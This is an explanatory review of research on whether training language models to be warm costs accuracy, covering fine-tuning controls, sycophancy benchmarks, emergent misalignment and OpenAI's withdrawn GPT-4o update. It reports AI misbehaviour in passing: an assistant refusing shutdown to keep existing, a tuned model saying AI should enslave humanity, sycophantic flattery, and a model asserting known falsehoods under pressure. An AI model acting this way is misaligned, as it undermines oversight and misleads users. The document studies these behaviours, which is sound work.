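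Ren and colleagues also describe a trend that reversed on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Larger models at first did worse because they repeated human errors more faithfully, but still larger models did better. The argument about warmth relies on similar reasoning, that a model which imitates human writing better also picks up more human faults. The reversal shows that such a trend can end once models become capable enough, or once developers train them differently.

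### How training on manner could spread to content

The argument also requires a model to learn something broader from warm replies than the replies contain. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, provide some reason to think that larger models generalise more broadly. An influence function estimates how adding a passage *z* to the training data would change the log-probability *f* of a particular output:

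influence of *z* on *f* = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the model's error on the passage, ∇*f* is the gradient of the output's log-probability, and *H* is the curvature of the training error. A positive result means the passage makes the output more likely. Calculating *H*⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers approximated it.

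In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to a shutdown because it wanted to continue existing and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the passages that most influenced this reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a scene with a lonely computer that wants its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both share few words with the reply but have a similar theme.

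By analogy, a small model might learn mainly friendly phrases from warm replies, while a large one might learn the general idea of comforting people and apply it to uncomfortable facts. This is plausible, but Grosse and colleagues did not test it. They analysed pretrained models, not the effects of fine-tuning, and their method estimates only small changes around a model's current parameters. Even the sophisticated patterns they found had surprising limits, since a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

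*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic example of training effects that spread. Models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including a statement that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

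*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. This fits the idea that capable models generalize more broadly from narrow training. However, the two models also differ in developer, training data and probably size, so their results don't show a trend with scale. The 20% figure also comes from questions chosen for the test, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary conversations.

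The control experiments are more relevant to warmth. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when similar insecure code was presented as educational material. The models therefore seem to have generalised from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than from the security flaws themselves. Warm replies that keep every fact correct imply an assistant that is both kind and accurate, so a model that generalises this way from them need not become less truthful.

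Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested social values more directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using an automated judge whose scoring rules either emphasised or played down values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with rules emphasising these values agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the one trained with rules playing them down.

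This supports the claim that rewarding kindness can also increase agreement with mistaken users. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that were especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment used a single small model, so it shows that small models can have the problem but not whether the problem grows with size.

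### Why a better learner might stay accurate

Human writing also contains many examples of kind people telling the truth. A friend may point out a mistake in a job application because an honest warning will help more than praise. Yoon and colleagues note that their formula could account for this if it measured how the listener will fare in the future as well as how good a remark makes them feel. In the poem example, if Bob were about to enter a competition, frank criticism might be both honest and helpful to him. A larger model might also learn these cases better, and soften its answers less where softening would do harm.

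Most conversations also don't require a choice between warmth and accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound. By this definition, a model that comforts an anxious user and still corrects a false belief about a medicine is not sycophantic. A well-trained warm model would have to learn this distinction, though the definition is not evidence that models can follow it.

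Large models have similarly learned to be kind in some situations and informative in others when someone tells them what a reply is for. In a second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins asked people and three large models to write their own feedback instead of choosing from a list. Human judges usually preferred replies written for the stated goal to replies written for a different one. They did so 25 points more often than chance when models wrote the replies and about 16 points more often than chance when people did.

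The most relevant evidence on model size comes from an experiment by Wei and colleagues on reducing sycophancy. They fine-tuned PaLM models on examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with whether the user believed it, leaving out claims that each model couldn't judge by itself. The examples contained no arithmetic, yet the larger models learned to reject false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. The 8B model instead began to agree with every false sum. Apparently the smallest model could not learn to separate truth from the user's approval as the larger ones did.

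A serious problem for the view that better learning makes the loss worse is that a better learner can also learn from its training data that a friendly assistant still corrects mistakes. But warmth fine-tuning may not teach this clearly. Its training replies preserve the original facts without necessarily showing the model how to disagree warmly with an upset user who is wrong. A large model might then fall back on the habits it learned from human writing.

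One could test this argument directly by fitting the polite-speech formula to the original and warm versions of Llama-8B and Llama-70B. If the argument is right, warmth fine-tuning should reduce the weight on information more in the larger model, and that model should lose accuracy mainly on questions where the truth is unwelcome.

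## The case that the fine-tuning data causes much of the loss

Warmth fine-tuning also trains a model on a particular set of conversations, which could make it less accurate whatever their tone. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested this by training three small models on such conversations, with and without rewriting them to sound warmer. The models lost about as much accuracy on factual questions either way. This seriously challenges the view that warmth itself causes the loss. But all three models had about 8 billion parameters, and the Oxford control experiment that points the other way used only larger models.

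### The same conversations without the warm tone

Shi and colleagues took their data from ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that the Oxford researchers had used. They thought that the 1,617 conversations in the Oxford experiment might be too few to train 8B models reliably, so they built a larger set of 15,870, balanced across the same six types of request. They prepared three versions of it:

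- The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies.
- In the warm version, every reply followed the Oxford warmth instructions.
- In the adaptive version, the tone depended on the request. Replies were direct for facts, math and code, firm when correcting a user, professional on medical, legal or safety matters, and warm when the user wanted emotional support.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on each version with the same settings. The last of these, called DeepSeek-8B here, is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. The next table shows how each model's scores changed, in percentage points. The MASK column measures honesty, and the other columns measure accuracy.

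| Model and training data | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no tone | −14 | −9 | −2 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | +2 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive | −9 | −6 | −7 | +2 | +20 |
| Qwen3-8B, no tone | +1 | −9 | −5 | −3 | +32 |
| Qwen3-8B, warm | −3 | −6 | −9 | −4 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B, adaptive | +8 | −7 | −5 | −5 | +37 |
| DeepSeek-8B, no tone | −27 | −3 | −14 | −10 | −26 |
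| DeepSeek-8B, warm | −23 | −2 | −5 | −9 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-8B, adaptive | −17 | −2 | −12 | −10 | +4 |

TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA allow the closest comparison with the Oxford experiment, which drew questions from all three. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after no-tone training, 5.9 after warm training and 5.8 after adaptive training, so the tone of the training replies made almost no difference to the average drop.

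No-tone training also made the models less empathetic. On CounselBench, which rates the empathy of answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, all three models' scores fell, by 0.22 to 0.91. Warm training raised the scores of Llama and DeepSeek-8B by 0.81 and 0.94, and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged. Models can therefore score lower on the accuracy tests without becoming warmer.

Individual results are less certain than the averages. A score near 50% can be off by chance by about 4 points on TriviaQA's 500 questions and about 9 points on MASK's 125 items. On TriviaQA, warm training lowered Llama's and Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4 points more than no-tone training did, but lowered DeepSeek-8B's by 9 points less. MASK results are even harder to interpret because training on the same conversations can greatly raise or lower a model's honesty score. No-tone training lowered Llama's by 16 points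 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 31% to 63%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." Their results support the first claim better than the second. The no-tone models show that a loss of this size can occur without a warm tone, but they don't show which feature of the conversations causes it.

### How a mismatch in data can lower scores

*InstructReplay* (2026) gives an example of distribution shift, the mismatch between training text and test tasks. Researchers fine-tuned a model on short factual answers, then asked it to write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The model wrote a single sentence and did not follow the lowercase instruction. Fine-tuning had trained it to give short answers, and it did so even on a task that needed a long one. It had probably not lost its knowledge of what a letter is.

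The same change affected other tests. The median solution to a set of math problems shrank from 242 words to 42. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the marking program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies shortened most tended to lose the most accuracy at following instructions (rank correlation 0.77).

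Shi and colleagues point out that ShareGPT also differs from the tests because it consists of conversations with several turns, while most of the tests consist of single questions with precise answers. On their math test, GSM8K, the models had to answer with just a number in a fixed computer-readable format. Llama scored only 39% on it before any fine-tuning, and a model just trained on conversations may score lower without becoming worse at arithmetic. In the Oxford experiment, where the models could reason step by step before answering, no GSM8K score changed by more than 3 points. The falls of 14 and 27 points after no-tone training may therefore be partly due to the format.

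Format is a less convincing explanation for TruthfulQA, where the models only had to choose between two answers. An older version of ChatGPT wrote the replies used for fine-tuning, and any mistakes in them could have caused some of that loss. Shi and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also shows that ordinary assistant data can make a small model less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies with no special tone. The model's accuracy on facts outside the training data fell 7.4 points from its peak during training. It fell only 1.7 points when the training also penalized the model for departing from its earlier output, and 0.9 points when the training adjusted only the attention layers, which pass information between words. Much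 of this kind of loss can therefore be avoided, even in a very small model.

### Training on data that matches the tests

If a mismatch causes the loss, better-matched data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues tried this with 4,803 examples from ten sources that resembled their tests. Math, logic and legal questions made up 40% of the examples, medical and safety questions 29%, emotional support 17%, and cases where a model should resist agreeing with the user 15%. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies in a uniformly warm tone and another in a tone suited to each source.

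The losses on factual questions almost disappeared. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the warm models lost an average of 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 after warm training on ShareGPT. The models with an adaptive tone lost 1.9. On GSM8K, no model lost more than 4 points with either tone.

Besides better matching, there are two other possible reasons. Some of the examples came from the training sections of the same benchmarks, including GSM8K and MedQA, so the models had trained on questions similar to those in the tests. That can't directly explain the results on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which supplied no training examples. The new data set was also 70% smaller, so with 32 examples per step and one pass through the data, the models trained for about 150 steps instead of nearly 500. Experiments on forgetting suggest that shorter training does less damage.

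The models may also have learned less warmth. On CounselBench, warm training raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 with ShareGPT but by only 0.14 with the matched data. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 0.39 with the matched data. Shi and colleagues caution that this test covers only 100 different questions and uses GPT-4o as a judge. Still, learning less warmth could explain part of the smaller loss. Training models on a no-tone version of the matched data would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers did not do this.

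Warmth still did harm on one measure. The table shows MASK honesty before and after training on the matched data.

| Model | Before training | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The paper's MASK results are its best evidence against its own claim that warmth is not the root cause. A typical MASK item asks for a persuasive article claiming that NASA faked the Moon landings. All three models became less honest after uniformly warm training, Llama by 23 points, and all three were more honest after training with an adaptive tone than with a warm one. Both versions used the same user prompts, so the mismatch between training and test data can't easily explain the difference. The style of the replies must have mattered, though the adaptive replies also included firm corrections that could have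 taught the models to resist false claims.

### Warmth without imitation

A system prompt can make a model warmer without any fine-tuning, so a mismatch in training data can't explain its effects. Shi and colleagues compared eight prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The plainest prompt asked for accurate, concise answers without emotional language. When they replaced it with the Oxford warmth prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Both losses are larger than those that followed warm fine-tuning. Some of the difference may come from dropping the request for accuracy, but warm instructions can make a small model less accurate even when its parameters stay the same.

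GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 to 2 points on those two tests but 11 on TriviaQA, where a correct answer in unexpected words could count as wrong. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional topics avoided most of the loss. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini's math score stayed within about a point of its score with the plain prompt, and Llama's TruthfulQA score rose to 80%.

Instructions of this kind can also reduce warmth where users need it. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt prioritizing accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to give validation when a conversation called for it. Even in the strongest models, tone and agreement with the user still tend to rise or fall together when a prompt changes one of them. The comparison did not measure what happens after personality tuning.

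Shi and colleagues also tested how emotional remarks affect accuracy. Their benchmark, EMOFACT, adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after 1,664 questions. They ran it on Llama and DeepSeek-8B before and after training on the matched data. With the remarks, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm one, while accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed for either. On a medical reasoning test, accuracy fell by 14 points for the original Llama and only 4 for the warm one, partly because the original sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering.

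These results do not replicate the Oxford finding that sadness greatly increased the accuracy Llama-8B lost from warmth training. But the warm Llama in this test was trained on different data and had lost little accuracy even without sadness. EMOFACT also leaves out the false beliefs that caused much of the accuracy loss in the Oxford study. To test sycophancy, Shi and colleagues used the same sets of opinion questions as the PaLM experiments. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiments don't show whether training without a warm tone would make a model equally likely to accept a user's factual mistake.

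A preliminary experiment used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B for empathetic replies. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points. TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores did not change. The model learned from its own replies rather than ChatGPT's, so imitating another model's writing can't explain the losses. But the training prompts were all emotional conversations, and the experiment was a single run with no comparison reward, so it is unclear whether empathy itself caused the losses.

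### The Oxford reply and its limits

The main argument against the data explanation is the cold control by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which models trained on the same ShareGPT conversations without warmth lost little or no accuracy. If the conversations themselves reduced accuracy, the cold models should have lost accuracy too.

This is a strong argument about the Oxford models, but the cold models are not a neutral comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to focus on "delivering information efficiently and clearly" when it wrote the cold replies. Training on such replies might improve a model's answers to factual questions and so cancel out damage from the rest of the data. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Lower learning rates also tend to do less damage, and they had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at less than half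 the rate used for the warm version because its behaviour was unstable at higher rates.

No-tone replies are a better control for the effect of the conversations, because nobody rewrote them to be especially efficient. But the two research groups' experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Oxford cold control | No-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-8B |
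| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.00002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 (open models) | 16 |
| Replies | Rewritten by GPT-4o to be cold | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Factual tests | Free text, graded leniently | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |

Over the whole of training, the models in the no-tone experiment were trained on about five times as many conversations as the open Oxford models, at twice the learning rate, so they had far more opportunity to drift from their original behaviour, regardless of their size.

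The test format could also hide part of the effect of warmth, because a warm model can't hedge or avoid the question on a multiple-choice test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth changes how models balance accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation, and most of the factual tests in the no-tone experiment give models little opportunity to make that trade-off.

### Does the cause of the loss change with model size?

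One way to reconcile the two controls is that small models suffer mainly from fine-tuning in general, while large models suffer mainly from warmth. If *A*₀, *A*ₙ and *A*w are a model's accuracy before training, after no-tone training and after warm training, its total loss is

*A*₀ − *A*w = (*A*₀ − *A*ₙ) + (*A*ₙ − *A*w).

The first bracket is the general damage, and the second is the extra damage from warmth. For the three 8B models, general damage averages 6.3 points across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, and the extra damage from warmth averages −0.4 points, so general damage accounts for the whole loss. If the cold models can stand in for no-tone models, most or all of the loss in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B comes from warmth instead. This pattern would also fit the evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new.

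If so, a small model and a large one could lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons, and the total loss might rise or fall with size depending on which cause's share changed faster. Better-matched training data would help the small model most, while the large one would need examples that show how to disagree kindly.

This is only a hypothesis, and one result from the Oxford experiment counts heavily against it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Llama-8B lost a quarter of a point on plain questions after warmth fine-tuning, while Shi and colleagues' warm version of the same model lost an average of 6 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. Model size can't explain that difference, so the cause must be the amount of training, the settings or the test format. Any of these could also explain why the two controls disagree.

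The general loss of accuracy also varied widely among the three 8B models. After no-tone training, DeepSeek-8B lost 14 points on TriviaQA and 10 on MedQA, while Qwen3-8B lost only 5 and 3. The two models are closely related and the same size, so their earlier training seems to have mattered more here than their number of parameters. A reasoning model may be especially vulnerable to training on ordinary chat, which doesn't include long reasoning before each answer.

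No published replication of the warmth experiment appears to vary model size. The nearest comparison, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), used prompts to give small models 275 personas and found no clear relation between size and the effect of an agreeable persona on sycophancy. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.22 for MiniCPM4 8B, which is the same size, and slightly negative for Gemma 3 1B. But most models became less sycophantic with a persona than without one, and prompted personas are a poor guide to the effects of warmth fine-tuning. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on stock phrases, warmth and sycophancy up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest commercial models.

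A few more training runs could settle much of this. The one that needs the least compute would train Llama-8B on the original replies in the 1,617 Oxford conversations, using the Oxford settings. If the model lost little accuracy on those free-text tests and the multiple-choice ones, the larger data set or stronger training would be the likely cause of the damage Shi and colleagues found. If it lost accuracy only on the multiple-choice tests, their format would be the cause.

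Testing the effect of size would require training no-tone, cold and warm versions of Llama-8B and Llama-70B on the same conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each size. If the hypothesis is right, the no-tone version of Llama-70B would lose much less accuracy, and the gap between it and the warm version would be wider. A university group could run these tests, since the Oxford researchers trained Llama-70B on three graphics processors.

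## The case that model generation matters more than parameter count

Models of the same size can lose very different amounts of accuracy from the same fine-tuning, as Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-8B did. This suggests that how well a model combines warmth with good judgment may depend mainly on its developer's training recipe, which changes with every generation. If so, a small new model could be both warmer and more reliable than a large old one. The evidence for this is fairly good for emotional support but much weaker for factual accuracy.

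### Forty-nine models in emotional-support conversations

The main study, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Yuming Huang and colleagues, Cylingo team, May 2026), compared 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. GPT-5.5 played a person seeking support with grief, loneliness, a relationship or a similar trouble in three-turn conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as how accurately the model named the user's feelings. A panel of five judge models from different families also judged a sample of 297 cases.

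Across 15 versions of Qwen from four generations, with a roughly 100-fold range of parameter counts, quality had a rank correlation of 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with parameter count. Among models with about 27 to 32 billion parameters, quality rose by 3.07 points across generations. Within a single generation, extra parameters improved quality only up to a certain size.

The gain at matched size is the strongest of these results, because a difference in parameter count can't explain it. The two correlations are harder to interpret. With only 15 models, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.9 for generation and between about 0.1 and 0.8 for size. The correlations also don't show how much each factor matters when the other stays the same. That depends on whether the newer models in the series also tended to be larger. If *r*gq, *r*sq and *r*gs are the correlations of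 generation with quality, size with quality, and generation with size, the correlation between generation and quality at equal size is approximately

(*r*gq − *r*sq × *r*gs) / √[(1 − *r*sq²)(1 − *r*gs²)].

Swapping generation and size in the formula gives the corresponding figure for size. The table shows the results for the two published correlations and three possible values of the third.

| Correlation between generation and size | Generation and quality, at equal size | Size and quality, in the same generation |
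|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Generation matters in every row, but size could matter almost as much or hardly at all. Another result that points towards size comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. In their analysis of these models, the Cylingo researchers found a correlation of 0.83 with total parameters and 0.77 with the parameters in use. They regard this as weak evidence for size, although 0.83 is slightly higher than the correlation for generation in the Qwen series.

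The researchers conclude that a developer who wants a more considerate model must improve its post-training and data rather than make it bigger. But a comparison of finished models can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of everything else that changes between generations.

The researchers had this problem when they studied reasoning modes. Three reasoning models had each scored about 2 points lower than a related chat model, which suggested that reasoning made models less considerate. When the researchers instead switched reasoning on and off within the same 11 models, the average effect was only 0.17 points and could have been zero, so they withdrew the earlier claim. A model's generation can't be switched in this way, so comparing generations still means comparing different models, as the first reasoning comparison did.

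### Why GPT-5 gave too much advice

Advice restraint, one of the nine qualities, is the ability to hold back advice when a user wants to be heard. By the researchers' own count, it ranked last in only 18 of 36 comparisons, although they call it the weakest quality of leading models everywhere. Its score also fell sharply between two OpenAI models. The table shows how the score changed between recent releases.

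| Earlier and later model | Change in advice restraint |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | −2.44 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | +1.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → V4-Flash | +0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air → GLM-5 | +1.66 |
| Qwen3.5 → Qwen3.6 | −0.33 |

The fall in GPT-5 was by far the largest among 26 generation changes. The fall also appeared when other models played the user, though it then averaged 1.77 points. GPT-5 also offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. The average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, because a loss of 2.44 points in one quality lowers that average by 0.27. A company that looked only at the average would probably have missed the problem.

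The researchers report that six changes of model generation raised restraint by more than 2 points, but also that 25 of the 26 changes were no larger than 1 point in either direction. These two claims contradict each other, so the evidence for large gains is weaker than the evidence for the single large fall.

With an extra instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only when asked, GPT-5's restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1's score rose by only 0.75 points with the same instruction, which could be chance.

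The one-sentence instruction in the prompt changed none of GPT-5's parameters, so the model must already have been able to hold back advice, and its training had made it less likely to do so by default. This is better evidence that the model wasn't too small to learn the ability than the comparison between generations is, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model.

But the instruction also described almost exactly what the judge would reward. To show restraint in ordinary use, a model has to recognise for itself which users want advice and which want to be heard. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could follow a rule against giving advice, which is easier.

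The size of the recovery is uncertain too. Two judges from other companies, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, measured gains of 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half the main judge's figure. The main judge had given GPT-5's ordinary replies unusually low scores, so its figure for the original fall may also be too large.

The Cylingo researchers suspect that training on human preferences caused the fall. People tend to reward replies that look helpful, so a model trained on their choices may start solving problems when it should listen. The researchers could not test this hypothesis because they had no access to OpenAI's training data. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss but remained 0.65 points below GPT-4.1, which suggests that later training methods can reverse much of such a fall, though not necessarily all of it.

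### What the scores can show about accuracy

Advice restraint can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a grieving user mentions doubling their dose of a herbal sleeping pill because they believe herbal pills are harmless. A model that only listens and comforts might score well on restraint but leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected. None of the nine qualities is a measure of whether a model gets ordinary facts right, so a newer generation could improve on all of them and still lose accuracy when its developer makes it warmer.

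The scores also agree only modestly with human opinion. When the researchers applied their scoring rules to 64 real conversations between people seeking and giving support, the rank correlation between the model judges' scores and the participants' own ratings was 0.40. It was only 0.15 on Kendall's tau, a stricter measure that handles tied ratings better. People often disagree about such conversations too, and the researchers estimate the correlation between their ratings at about 0.45. The judge models' scores matched one another much more closely than they matched people's ratings, which could mean that the models all give high scores to kinds of replies that many users don't like.

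Such a shared preference could favour newer generations, because recent models may write more like the recent models that judged them, whether or not users find them more supportive. The researchers checked for this with judges released up to 17 months apart and found that agreement depended on a judge's capability, not its release date. This makes the explanation less likely, but only ratings from many more people could rule it out.

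### Sycophancy across releases

If successive training recipes made models more eager to please, sycophancy should rise from one release to the next. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for this trend in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They took 30 decisions from earlier research, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. For each decision, they wrote opening messages from two users leaning in opposite directions, then sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies.

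Their main measure of sycophancy is whether a model raises an argument more often when the argument suits the user:

P(raised, if it supports the user's leaning) − P(raised, if it opposes the user's leaning).

A model that gave every user the same balanced list would score zero for sycophancy. In an experiment with 1,500 people, the economists' standard chatbot scored 29 percentage points and gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. That works out to roughly 75% of the possible arguments on the user's side and 46% of those on the other. The 102 other models were about as sycophantic on average, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

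This is useful evidence against the idea that models flatter more simply because they become more capable, since capability rose a lot over the same period. It is weaker evidence about training recipes, because a flat trend across 17 companies could hide large changes in opposite directions, just as the average score hid GPT-5's advice restraint. The models also differ in size, and most were probably not released in versions that differ only in personality.

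The measure also captures slant, not false statements. A model can mention only the arguments for buying a risky share and still get every fact about it right. In the experiment, the standard chatbot's arguments were one-sided but still contained information that people could use. People who used it did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations, than people who decided without it.

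### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A company can change a model's manner quickly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to improve the model's default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

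The update kept the GPT-4o name, and OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training, so the parameter count probably stayed the same. This makes it one of the clearest real-world cases of a training recipe changing a model's behaviour without a change in size.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. In reinforcement learning, several signals score each reply, and the training program combines the scores using different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

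The next table uses invented scores to show how this can happen. The combined score weights the main signal at 0.7 and user feedback at 0.3.

| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely corrects the user | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

Adding user feedback would make training slightly favour agreement, even though the main signal still scores the correction higher. Because training repeats such comparisons many times, a small difference in score can produce a large change in behaviour.

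Users don't always rate flattery highly. When the economists Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. People making decisions for money may notice one-sided advice that they would give a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat. The chatbot in the experiment was also much more sycophantic than a typical commercial model.

Before the GPT-4o release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including math, coding and chat performance. Most users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The company has since promised to add such tests, and to let problems with personality, reliability or hallucination (false statements presented as fact) block a release.

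Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives accuracy figures from before and after the update, so they don't show whether the flattering version got more facts wrong. They also don't allow a comparison with the Oxford experiment, where warmth fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on plain questions by about 4 percentage points.

### Later changes to GPT-5

Users soon made the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was too cold. OpenAI responded by making the model less formal and more likely to use phrases such as "good question". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company found no increase in flattery in its internal tests.

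This result is what we would expect if a better training recipe could add warmth without sycophancy. But the article gives no figures for flattery or accuracy, and the company tested its own product. The change was also modest, and adding a few friendly phrases at the start of a reply is much less likely to affect its content than training a model to validate users' feelings throughout.

In a second update, on October 3, 2025, OpenAI trained the model to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards help, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. It also compares the new version with the one from August 15 on mental health, emotional reliance and attempts to get around the model's safety rules, but not on factual accuracy.

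The addendum shows that a company can publish a before-and-after test of a change in emotional behaviour. Testing the same two versions on factual questions, including some from sad or mistaken users, would have taken little extra work.

Later releases make the comparison harder, because companies often change a model's personality and accuracy at the same time. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant both more accurate and more personal in May 2026, the improvement in accuracy could have hidden a loss caused by the new personality. For example, better training might reduce errors from 10% to 6%, and a warmer personality might then raise them to 8%. The company could correctly announce a 20% fall in errors, although the fall would have been 40% without the new personality.

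### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report the tests it ran before releasing its models, contain some evidence on both sides. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

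The improvement from one Sonnet to the next fits the view that generation matters. The new training may have reduced flattery partly by making the model less warm, which would explain the extra discouraging replies. Sonnet 5 was still less well aligned than recent models from Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos classes. Capability therefore still seemed to matter among recent models, though Anthropic doesn't attribute the difference to size.

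A newer model is not always more honest, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model as the company's most capable at the time. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

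That is a concern for personality tuning, because a warm model might treat small falsehoods told to please someone as harmless. But the pressure in these tests came from an operator's instructions, not a user's feelings, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the result to a change in personality.

On factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Suppose a net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model with 60 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 refusals scores 45. If it then answers more questions and gets 66 right and 21 wrong, it still scores 45, but its users receive 40% more false statements. Training a model to have a personality could have the same effect if it makes the model decline less often, so a company should publish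 right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

More capable models also don't always handle emotional matters better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and professional work, but similar results on mental health.

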